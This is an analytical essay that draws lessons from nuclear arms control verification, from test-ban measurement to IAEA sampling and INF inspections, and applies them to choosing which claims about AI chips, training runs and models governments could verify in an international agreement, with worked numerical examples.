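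In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They now had to measure explosions as well as detect them, and the same explosion shakes the ground more in hard rock than in soft. Suppose seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in an explosion's power. If analysts misjudge the effect of the rock by 0.3 of a magnitude, their estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of nearly 380.

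American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable breaches, and scientists argued over whether the measurements supported them. The United States did not ratify the treaty until the two sides agreed on how to measure explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and they ratified the treaty in 1990, 16 years after signing it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier study by Baker, who also led the RAND paper, reports that a companion treaty on peaceful explosions allowed on-site inspections only when an explosion came close enough to the limit. This reserved the most intrusive checks for the cases where a measurement error mattered most.

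### Launchers instead of warheads

The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, mainly underground silos and submarine tubes. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* recounts that officials had looked hard for ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Satellites could photograph launchers, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

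A satellite photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Shortly before the talks, the United States had tested MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. SALT I didn't limit them, and its text, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative publishes, allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. A country that replaced 1,000 single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying three each would triple its warheads without adding a launcher. Warhead numbers kept growing, which seriously undercut the agreement's value, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. SALT I left MIRVs unlimited partly because satellites couldn't show warhead numbers, but also because the United States was about five years ahead in MIRVs and had little incentive to give them up.

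Later treaties moved closer to counting warheads. SALT II, which the United States signed in 1979 but never ratified, capped missiles with multiple warheads at 1,320. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads directly. The host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

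### Banning a whole class

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles instead of capping it. Once the deadline for destroying old missiles had passed, finding a single one would prove a breach, whereas an inspector who found one missile under a cap of 500 would learn very little. Baker adds that a country would need flight tests to maintain or improve banned missiles, so monitoring for them could be enough to detect a violation.

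Finding that one missile could still be difficult, because these missiles were small and their launchers could move at night without being seen by satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. It next proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Under the final treaty, foreign monitors lived near the site, watched its perimeter and measured large objects that left through its gates.

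The inspections ended after a set period. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States later withdrew from the treaty. A ban makes a discovery easier to interpret, but the accuser still has to persuade others that the discovery is real.

### From one bomb to a sampling plan

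The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) derived its numbers from the act it wanted to prevent:

1. The harmful act is that a state without nuclear weapons takes material from a civilian plant and builds a bomb.
2. The amount that matters, called a "significant quantity", is roughly what one bomb requires. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.
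3. The warning time depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a loss within one month for material that is nearly ready to use, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment.
4. The IAEA then chooses a probability of detection, which is 90% to 95% for the most sensitive material.

These choices determine how much inspectors have to check. Suppose a store has 2,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state that empties eight has a significant quantity. If inspectors check a random fraction f of the containers, their chance of opening at least one of the eight is about 1 − (1 − f)^8, so they need to check a quarter of the containers, or about 500, for a 90% chance. If the state instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 containers, inspectors need to check only about 57 for the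 same chance, but their instruments must be precise enough to detect that a tenth of a container's plutonium is missing. The IAEA combines quick, rough checks of many containers with precise checks of a smaller sample.

Critics say a bomb could need only between an eighth and a half of the material the IAEA assumes. If the true amount were 4 kg, checking a quarter of the containers would give only a 68% chance of detection. They also argue that the timeliness goals are out of date, because states can now enrich uranium faster. The IAEA could change both the assumed amount and the timeliness goals without changing its method.

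The larger weakness was where inspectors looked. According to Baker, no state has tried to take a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. Iraq came close to a bomb before its defeat in 1991, partly by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA then negotiated Additional Protocols, which let it investigate suspected sites almost anywhere in a state. The protocols have had no known major failure, but few states have put them to a serious test. Confirming that a state is hiding nothing also remains slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished that assessment for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

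### Enough warning to respond

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a more general standard at its 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

This standard lets small violations go undetected. The United States accepted the INF inspections knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some breaches. Britain had reasoned similarly about the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Spies might miss a few extra tons on a warship, but a prohibited battleship would take years to build, mostly in the open, which left plenty of time to react.

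It also depends on whether the verifier can act usefully on the warning. The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy followed, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

### What inspectors learn along the way

Coe and Vaynman explain that governments often refuse more inspection because access that shows a state isn't making forbidden weapons may also show how to attack its bases or where its forces are weak. An agreement has to allow enough access to detect cheating without giving the verifier a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

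Their mathematical model first considers an agreement that relies only on spies and satellites. If we leave out the discount for future gains, such an agreement is possible when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total the two sides gain from the agreement compared with having none, which is also the most the verifier can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much more a side gets if its cheating succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5, then τ must be at least 0.28.

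If satellites provide a τ of only 0.2, inspections might make up the difference. But if the inspections also change who would win a war, the verifier has a reason to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of hiding his weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between inspection and security, the 2003 war would have been avoided. That is hard to prove, but the case shows that a government may refuse inspection for reasons other than hiding weapons.

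Inspections can also reveal weakness. Britain resisted them in the early 1930s partly because France would have seen how few weapons Britain had and doubted the British promise to help against Germany. Soviet leaders accepted the INF inspections after concluding that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

The model assumes that the verifier can miss an attempt to cheat but never raises a false alarm. This assumption suits missiles better than AI chips. With monitors like those researchers have tested on chips, an honest state could lose the benefits of an agreement because of a false alarm, and that risk makes the agreement less valuable to it.

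### Missiles and fermenters

The severity of this trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A verifier needs better intelligence or closer access when the uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Close access to a highly integrated technology exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

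| Military and civilian uses | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953: the worst prospects |

When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet military missiles were hard to tell apart from space rockets because the space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. The United States therefore demanded inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I became possible. Coe and Vaynman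 credit better satellites rather than this clearer distinction, but both probably helped. States can also create such distinctions on purpose. START I, for example, required different types of missile to have features that inspectors or satellites could recognise.

Biotechnology is much harder to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but still has no standing inspection system, partly for these reasons and partly because of disputes over export controls and biodefence. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because it is so hard to verify. This is a little generous to the theory, since states did sign the convention.

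### How far AI compute resembles either

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be like biotechnology and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and states won't want to reveal the code that could show which is which. They suggest agreements about behaviour instead, but a verifier would detect a violation only after the damage was done.

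Baker is more hopeful, largely because he counts only training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He compares each obstacle with one that nuclear negotiators overcame. States would have to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. Inspectors would work close to valuable secrets, but they have already done so around centrifuges and warheads. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, provided consumer chips didn't offer a way around the rules. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. Verification also has an advantage with AI, because the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium.

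This optimism depends on engineers developing secure, private and affordable ways to check the chips, and on governments setting up a limited system early that they can extend later. Starting small has good precedents. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The technology is less settled. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese authors, still described the available mechanisms in late November as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

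War on the Rocks places AI compute between the missile silo and the fermenter. A large cluster is big, expensive and stays in one place, like a silo, but it resembles a fermenter in that the same chips can serve customers, support an army or train a new model. Records that prove a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A rival could store these records and learn more from them later with better AI. The essay proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what was collected. The soft cover over New START warheads did this for missiles, but whether it can work for AI compute against a determined state is still conjecture.

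Some differences from nuclear weapons make AI harder to verify. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in thirty years, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Counting chips therefore has the same weakness as counting launchers, because each chip or launcher may deliver more while the total stays the same. A model can also be copied without leaving the gap in the inventory that stolen plutonium would. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

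*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can independently check the physical measurements used in arms control, while no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance. Nuclear precedents are therefore much more useful for checking a chip inventory than for checking claims about what a model can do.

The political bargain may also be different for AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other, so a small secret lead was worth little. War on the Rocks warns that a government that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI has much less reason to accept monitoring, even if the monitoring works.

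## How should a verification target be chosen?

Two governments that both want monitoring still have to decide what to monitor, and the claims that are easiest to check are rarely the ones they care about most. Harack and colleagues examined part of this problem in 2025 by rating six sample agreements on whether states could verify each one at the time, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

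| Sample agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
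| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing knowledge or chips has political limits because the state that gives them away must accept the risk of misuse. Pooling resources is easier to verify because members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses their contributions. Limits on training and rules about testing mostly fall under data centre regulation, which has the largest gap between the two ratings.

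The "yes" for data centres is more convincing because Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI. But it is still a forecast, and it depends on the five years of serious effort. Without political will, they expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable.

Experts disagree even more about special hardware for checks between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years to impossible, perhaps partly because the experts had different hardware in mind. Harack and colleagues think new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, while separate devices attached to the network might take as little as several months of focused work. A government choosing a target now would be unwise to pick a claim that only future chips could verify, unless it has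 a fallback.

Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect hardware could verify compliance with a rule that misses its purpose. Where drafters can't target the harm precisely, the researchers suggest setting a cautious threshold and having experts reassess it regularly. Better engineering can strengthen the evidence for a claim, but only choosing a better claim can bring what is verified closer to the rule's goal.

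### The main claims compared

In the table, closeness is a judgement of how fully the government's question would be answered if the claim were known to be true.

| Claim | Goal | Closeness to the goal | Present means of checking | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These chips are where their owner says | Enforce export controls | High for smuggling, low for remote rental | Signal timing, visits | Locations of data centres |
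| No large cluster is missing from the list | Support any limit on large-scale compute | Necessary, but not enough alone | Satellites, sales records, intelligence | Military sites, if inspectors search for clusters |
| No training run above X started without notice | Get early warning of a more capable model | Medium, and falling as algorithms improve | Chip counts and job logs; recomputation is at the pilot stage | Timing and size of training runs |
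| These chips do only inference | Detect or slow AI development | Low to medium, because reinforcement learning is largely inference | Chip sensors and power probes, in small tests | Patterns of work |
| These chips serve only model M | Keep untested models out of use | Fairly high | Attestation for regulators; recomputation is at the pilot stage | Prompts and answers |
| M passed the agreed tests | Prevent the release of a dangerous model | High if the tests are good | Outside evaluators, confidential evaluation | The model's abilities, the test questions |
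| Nobody uses M for a forbidden purpose | Prevent misuse | Very high | Refusal tests, contracts, usage logs | Private conversations, military plans |
| The company reports every serious incident on time | Limit damage and learn from accidents | High for accidents, low for planned violations | Victims' reports, decoys, planted incidents | Weaknesses in security |
| AI leads a stated share of the company's research | Control the pace of development | Medium | The company's own ratings; evaluators could check samples | Research plans |

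When a claim is closer to the government's goal, the current methods for checking it are usually weaker, and checking it puts more sensitive secrets at risk. Chip location is a partial exception, because a government that only wants to stop smuggling can check something close to its goal, though doing so reveals where the data centres are.

Harack and colleagues favour claims about how developers create AI systems over claims about how people use them. They argue that agreements about the sources of power tend to be more stable, and that it is too early to know which uses will matter most. This argument is good when a government fears a rival's general advances, but weaker when it fears a specific misuse, because a limit on creating models also prevents harmless uses and does not affect models that already exist.

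The choice of claim also determines which equipment is worth building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that engineers could add to existing chips and that would reveal tampering. Such a meter could help check whether chips did only inference, but it would not help check a test score. For test scores, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluation in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions of this technology.

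### A procedure in seven steps

There appears to be no established method for choosing among these claims, although the literature supplies some of the parts. Scher and Thiergart organise ways of checking around three example policy goals, and Shih and colleagues examine how governance goals can become claims that somebody can check. The following procedure is a synthesis of such work and of the arms control cases, and nobody has tried it in a negotiation:

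1. Name the decision that the information would change.
2. Define the violation that matters and the warning time needed.
3. List the candidate claims.
4. Compare them on closeness to the goal, detection, false alarms, intrusion, cost and durability.
5. Set the confidence required.
6. Combine claims to cover what each one misses.
7. Fix a date for reviewing the choice.

The procedure starts with a government decision, because a check isn't worth doing if no answer could change what the government does. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, describes a situation in which the answer would matter. When someone discovers how to make AI safer at every level of performance, competing developers may give up some of the extra safety to push performance further. A government deciding whether to hold its own developers to a higher standard would want to know whether foreign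 developers were meeting it too, and knowing where their chips were located wouldn't help it decide.

Suppose a government fears a model that could break into hospital computers. It must decide whether to order hospitals to do emergency security work, which takes four months. The violation that matters is preparing such a model for release without telling the government at least four months ahead. All numbers in this example are invented.

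The warning time limits how long a verifier can take to notice. Suppose training takes three months, and the developer then uses the model internally for five months before releasing it. The government is considering two claims:

- **The notice claim (A):** no training run above 10^26 FLOP has started without notice.
- **The register claim (B):** every model running on more than 1,000 chips, including inside the company, has passed an agreed test and is on a register.

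The verifier has four months to find a breach of the notice claim, because that breach happens eight months before release, but only one month to find a breach of the register claim, which happens when internal use starts. Harack and colleagues point out that time can pass between the prover's act, its record of the act, the verifier's check and the response. All of these delays have to fit within the four months or the one month.

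### Comparing the two claims

Baker and colleagues judged verification methods by their effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of setup and cost. Those criteria show how well a method checks a claim. Choosing which claim to check also requires estimating how closely the claim matches the goal and how long it will keep matching it.

One way to estimate closeness is to ask experts to list the possible paths to the harm, give each a probability, and add up the probabilities of the paths that would breach the claim. For example, a developer might reach the dangerous model through a huge secret run, a smaller run with better algorithms, or further training of an existing model. Only the huge run would breach the notice claim.

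| | Notice claim (A) | Register claim (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful paths that breach the claim | 40% | 80% |
| Share of those breaches caught in time | 90% | 60% |
| Share of all harmful paths caught | 36% | 48% |
| False alarms when the developer is honest | 2% | 5% |
| What the developer must open up | Chip counts and job logs | Sampled prompts and answers, in a sealed system |
| Cost per year | $20 million | $60 million |
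| Share of harmful paths that breach the claim in two years | 20% | 70% |

The third row is the product of the two above it. Checking the notice claim catches 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of harmful paths, and checking the register claim catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The register claim is therefore the better target on this measure, even though it is harder to check. Better monitoring of the notice claim couldn't change this, because even a perfect check would catch only 40%.

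The estimate of closeness is the least certain number, but the choice of target doesn't always depend on its exact value. With 60% detection, the register claim remains the better choice as long as it covers more than 60% of harmful paths. Experts can therefore choose a target without settling whether the true share is 70% or 90%, but they need to resolve the disagreement if some of them think it is 50%.

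Detection also depends on how much hardware the check covers. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a foolproof system covers 80% of a prover's chips. For a company with 150,000 H100s, the other 20% is 30,000 chips, enough to do the 96-day run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example. A company with 15,000 H100s would have 3,000 unmonitored chips, which would need more than two and a half years for the same run. Leaving 20% of chips unmonitored could therefore defeat the scheme at the larger company but be harmless at the smaller one.

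The parties should first remove any claim whose intrusion or cost one of them could never accept, and then compare the rest. Scoring every row and adding up the points would be a mistake, because a high score for closeness can't compensate if a military will never let prompts into a system that a rival helped to build.

Verifying the register claim catches a third more harmful paths but costs three times as much. Whether the extra $40 million a year is worth spending depends on the harm. It is small compared with the damage from a wave of attacks on hospitals, but large for a danger that the government could handle in other ways.

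### What an alarm would mean

The confidence required depends on what the verifier intends to do with an alarm. Suppose 5% of developers are violating the notice claim, and the check detects 90% of violations. If the false alarm rate is 2%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm means a violation:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

Among 1,000 developers, the same rates would mean that 50 are violating the claim and the check catches 45 of them. The check also falsely flags 19 of the 950 honest developers, so 45 of the 64 alarms, or 70%, are real. If the false alarm rate is 20%, perhaps because the verifier relies on crude power readings instead of job logs, there are 190 false alarms, and only 45 of the 235 alarms, or 19%, are real.

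In both cases, a developer that sets off no alarm has less than a 1% chance of being in violation. A high false alarm rate therefore makes an alarm much less informative, but it hardly changes what can be inferred when there is no alarm. These results also depend on the assumption that 5% of developers cheat. If only 1% did, just 31% of alarms from the better check would indicate a real violation.

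A government could reasonably order hospitals to improve their security on a 70% chance that an alarm is real, since the work is useful even if it is false. It would want much more certainty before publicly accusing another state. Baker and colleagues list steps between doing nothing and imposing a full penalty. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate one issue, demand a more intrusive check in one place, demand a temporary pause at a cluster, or impose a partial penalty.

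Such steps can make a noisy check useful. Suppose investigators look into all 235 alarms from the cruder check, confirm 90% of the real violations, and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They would confirm about 40 real violations and 10 false ones, so about 81% of confirmed alarms would be real. But they would also have investigated 190 honest developers, who might not tolerate this for long.

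An agreement to give warning can work with less confidence in verification than one that limits what each side may build. War on the Rocks calls warning a weaker bargain because both sides continue developing AI. A government that misses a violation loses some preparation time, but it hasn't held back its own developers in return for a promise the other side didn't keep.

To deter cheating, the verifier needs to know what a cheater stands to gain. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a rule from computer security, which says that a party that wants to keep its cheating secret is deterred if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a party would gain 10 by cheating and lose 25 if caught, a detection rate above 40% should be enough. When a state thinks AI could decide a war, its gain and loss are very hard to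 estimate, so a verifier should leave a wide margin.

### Combining claims and reviewing the choice

Several methods can check one claim, which raises the chance of detecting a breach. Adding another claim covers more of the ways to cause the harm. Suppose that 30% of harmful paths breach both the notice claim and the register claim, 10% breach only the notice claim, 50% breach only the register claim, and 10% breach neither. If the two checks fail independently, the verifier misses 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of paths that breach both. In total it catches:

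(0.30 × 0.96) + (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 68%

This is well above the 48% from the register claim alone. The gain would be smaller if both checks relied on the same equipment, because one successful attack could then defeat both. False alarms also add up, so an honest developer would set off at least one about 7% of the time.

The 68% figure is reasonable for a regulator overseeing many developers, most of whom might break a rule through haste or carelessness. It is too optimistic when the other party is a determined rival, which would look for a path that breaches neither claim. In that case, the parties should examine the least protected path and choose the next claim to cover it.

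Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all four claims in their scheme, and the layers are meant to be largely independent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. In the example, they have one advantage over the technical layers, which is that an employee might report a dangerous project even if it breached neither claim.

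The parties should use the durability row to set the review date. If the share of harmful paths that breach the notice claim falls from 40% to 20% within two years, checking that claim would catch only 18% of harmful paths, down from 36%, even if detection stayed at 90%. Checking the register claim would catch 42%, down from 48%. The parties should review the choice after a year, and sooner if a much smaller run produces a model as capable as the ones they are worried about.

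A fixed limit cannot last forever, even if it is reviewed. Baker and colleagues think preventing a particular capability indefinitely is probably not viable as chips and algorithms improve. They suggest governments could instead use verification to monitor the newest models, so that they can understand a new capability and use it for defence before it spreads. In the hospital example, the agreement would have succeeded if the hospitals finished their security work in time, even if many developers later had similar models.

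### Where should the work begin?

Developers of verification tools can't wait for a finished treaty, but they disagree about what they need to know before they start. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that governments and companies first name the claims they most want verified. There is a good practical case for this, because funding is limited. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for devices that would guarantee how AI chips behave, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. A field with so little funding could easily spend several years on a tool that no government wants.

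But officials may not know what to ask for. So far they have mostly demanded reports from companies, and it is hard to infer from this what they would want from a rival state. They may also choose whatever is easiest to explain, or change their minds after an election. Amodo allows for this by encouraging several teams to design systems for different claims, so that governments have options later.

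Another approach is to start with the sensor readings that chips already report, which cost almost nothing to collect. Publicly funded clusters could run jobs at the right scale and publish the readings, labelled with the job that was running. Leading companies also run jobs at that scale but probably won't publish labelled data, and individual researchers would publish it but don't have enough chips. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, was used to train a fully open model, and its operators could publish labelled readings. Other countries could do the same.

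Voluntary readings would help establish the false alarm rate on ordinary work at scale, which is one of the largest gaps in the evidence. They would be much weaker evidence about cheating, because an owner can forge them and the clusters offered for testing are the ones nobody suspects. A company might also cite its voluntary readings as a reason to refuse stronger checks. The greatest risk is that negotiators adopt the inference claim simply because it has the most data, even though a developer could do much of its reinforcement learning without breaching it.

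Baker and colleagues would first build a more general ability to identify which models, data and code ran on the chips. A verifier needs this to check whether a model passed a safety test, whether its training data included weapons research, or whether a country is sharing the model it promised to share. Governments could therefore develop this ability now and choose the rules later. The Institute for Progress similarly wants to create options for future cooperation. It recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

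This is probably the best use of most of the engineering money, because so many claims depend on it. It would have helped with both claims in the hospital example, but it would do little for claims about chip smuggling, a company's general cybersecurity or small-scale use. Engineers would also still have to guess how quickly the system must produce an answer. As of early 2025, most of the specific research problems that Baker and colleagues list were getting little or no work.

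*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets the most demanding goal. It argues that totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the split between training and inference, are little help in judging whether a developer followed rules on testing or use. The draft's proposed system would record evidence of every forward pass, which is one run of data through a model. The hardest violation it aims to detect is a permitted model doing forbidden work. The draft argues that a system able to detect this could also detect unregistered models and hidden training. It asks readers whether this goal is too ambitious.

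Total compute is a sufficient target for some goals. For example, a chip count can be enough to rule out a large training run by a small operator. The case against relying on totals is much stronger for rules about particular models or uses. But even a complete record of inputs and outputs may not reveal a user's purpose, which is the hardest thing to verify, so the most expensive system could still fail to establish it.

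A government can combine these approaches. Officials could start by naming two or three decisions they expect to face, which would take weeks and is easier than naming technical claims. Meanwhile, public clusters could collect data on honest work, and engineers could focus on identifying models, data and code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends starting with simpler methods, such as company reports and tamper-resistant records, because advanced chip features would take a few years to reach enough of the world's compute. Baker and colleagues would pilot each tool and then have skilled attackers test it before anyone mass-produces it.

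### When better monitoring reveals more

A system that can answer almost any question is useful to negotiators who haven't decided what to ask, but it is also more dangerous to the party it monitors. War on the Rocks argues that better monitoring technology can increase that danger. The analysis that helps a verifier find a forbidden run also helps it work out secrets from records that seemed harmless when the parties agreed to share them.

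A quarterly statement that a laboratory stayed below a limit reveals very little, but daily figures on chip use could show when each experiment started, how long it ran and how often the chips failed. A rival could compare these figures with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready.

AI also gives the prover better ways to cheat, so the verifier may ask for more data. Politicians who oppose the agreement can cite any remaining uncertainty to demand even more. The essay's central claim is that easing one of these problems can make another worse.

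Designers of verification systems have answered parts of this argument. Under the low-trust draft, confidential data stays inside the building. Baker and colleagues would limit the output of a test to as little as "pass" or "fail" and exempt small-scale computing. Harack and colleagues point out that a check does not harm security if it reveals only compliance, or if the other side's intelligence agencies already know whatever else it would reveal. They also propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard, where the verifier's tests could run on the prover's data without either side seeing the other's secrets.

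These designs protect the content of the records better than their timing. A stream of hashes could still show when a data centre was busy, unless the device sent them at a constant rate. Other leaks may be hard to foresee. Harack and colleagues consider putting military AI chips in sealed shipping containers. A state could hide the containers while sensors inside reported that nobody had tampered with them. They note that a rival could set off a small earthquake and locate a container from the exact time its sensors detected the shock. Less sensitive instruments and better shielding would help, but the researchers don't expect any of their remedies to be perfect.

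The War on the Rocks argument is therefore a good reason to judge how intrusive a claim is by what it would reveal over several years, combined with everything else a rival knows. It is a weaker reason to reject verification altogether, because the parties can limit what a rival learns by choosing narrow claims and infrequent reports.

They can also delay the reports. Harack and colleagues suggest that a prover could keep its records sealed for an agreed time, so that they are less useful to a rival by then. In the hospital example, the verifier has four months to find a breach of the notice claim, so a 60-day delay would be tolerable. It has only one month for the register claim, so the same delay would make that check useless. Two governments that refused to share records any sooner would have to choose the notice claim, although by these figures it covers only half as many of the harmful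 paths as the register claim.
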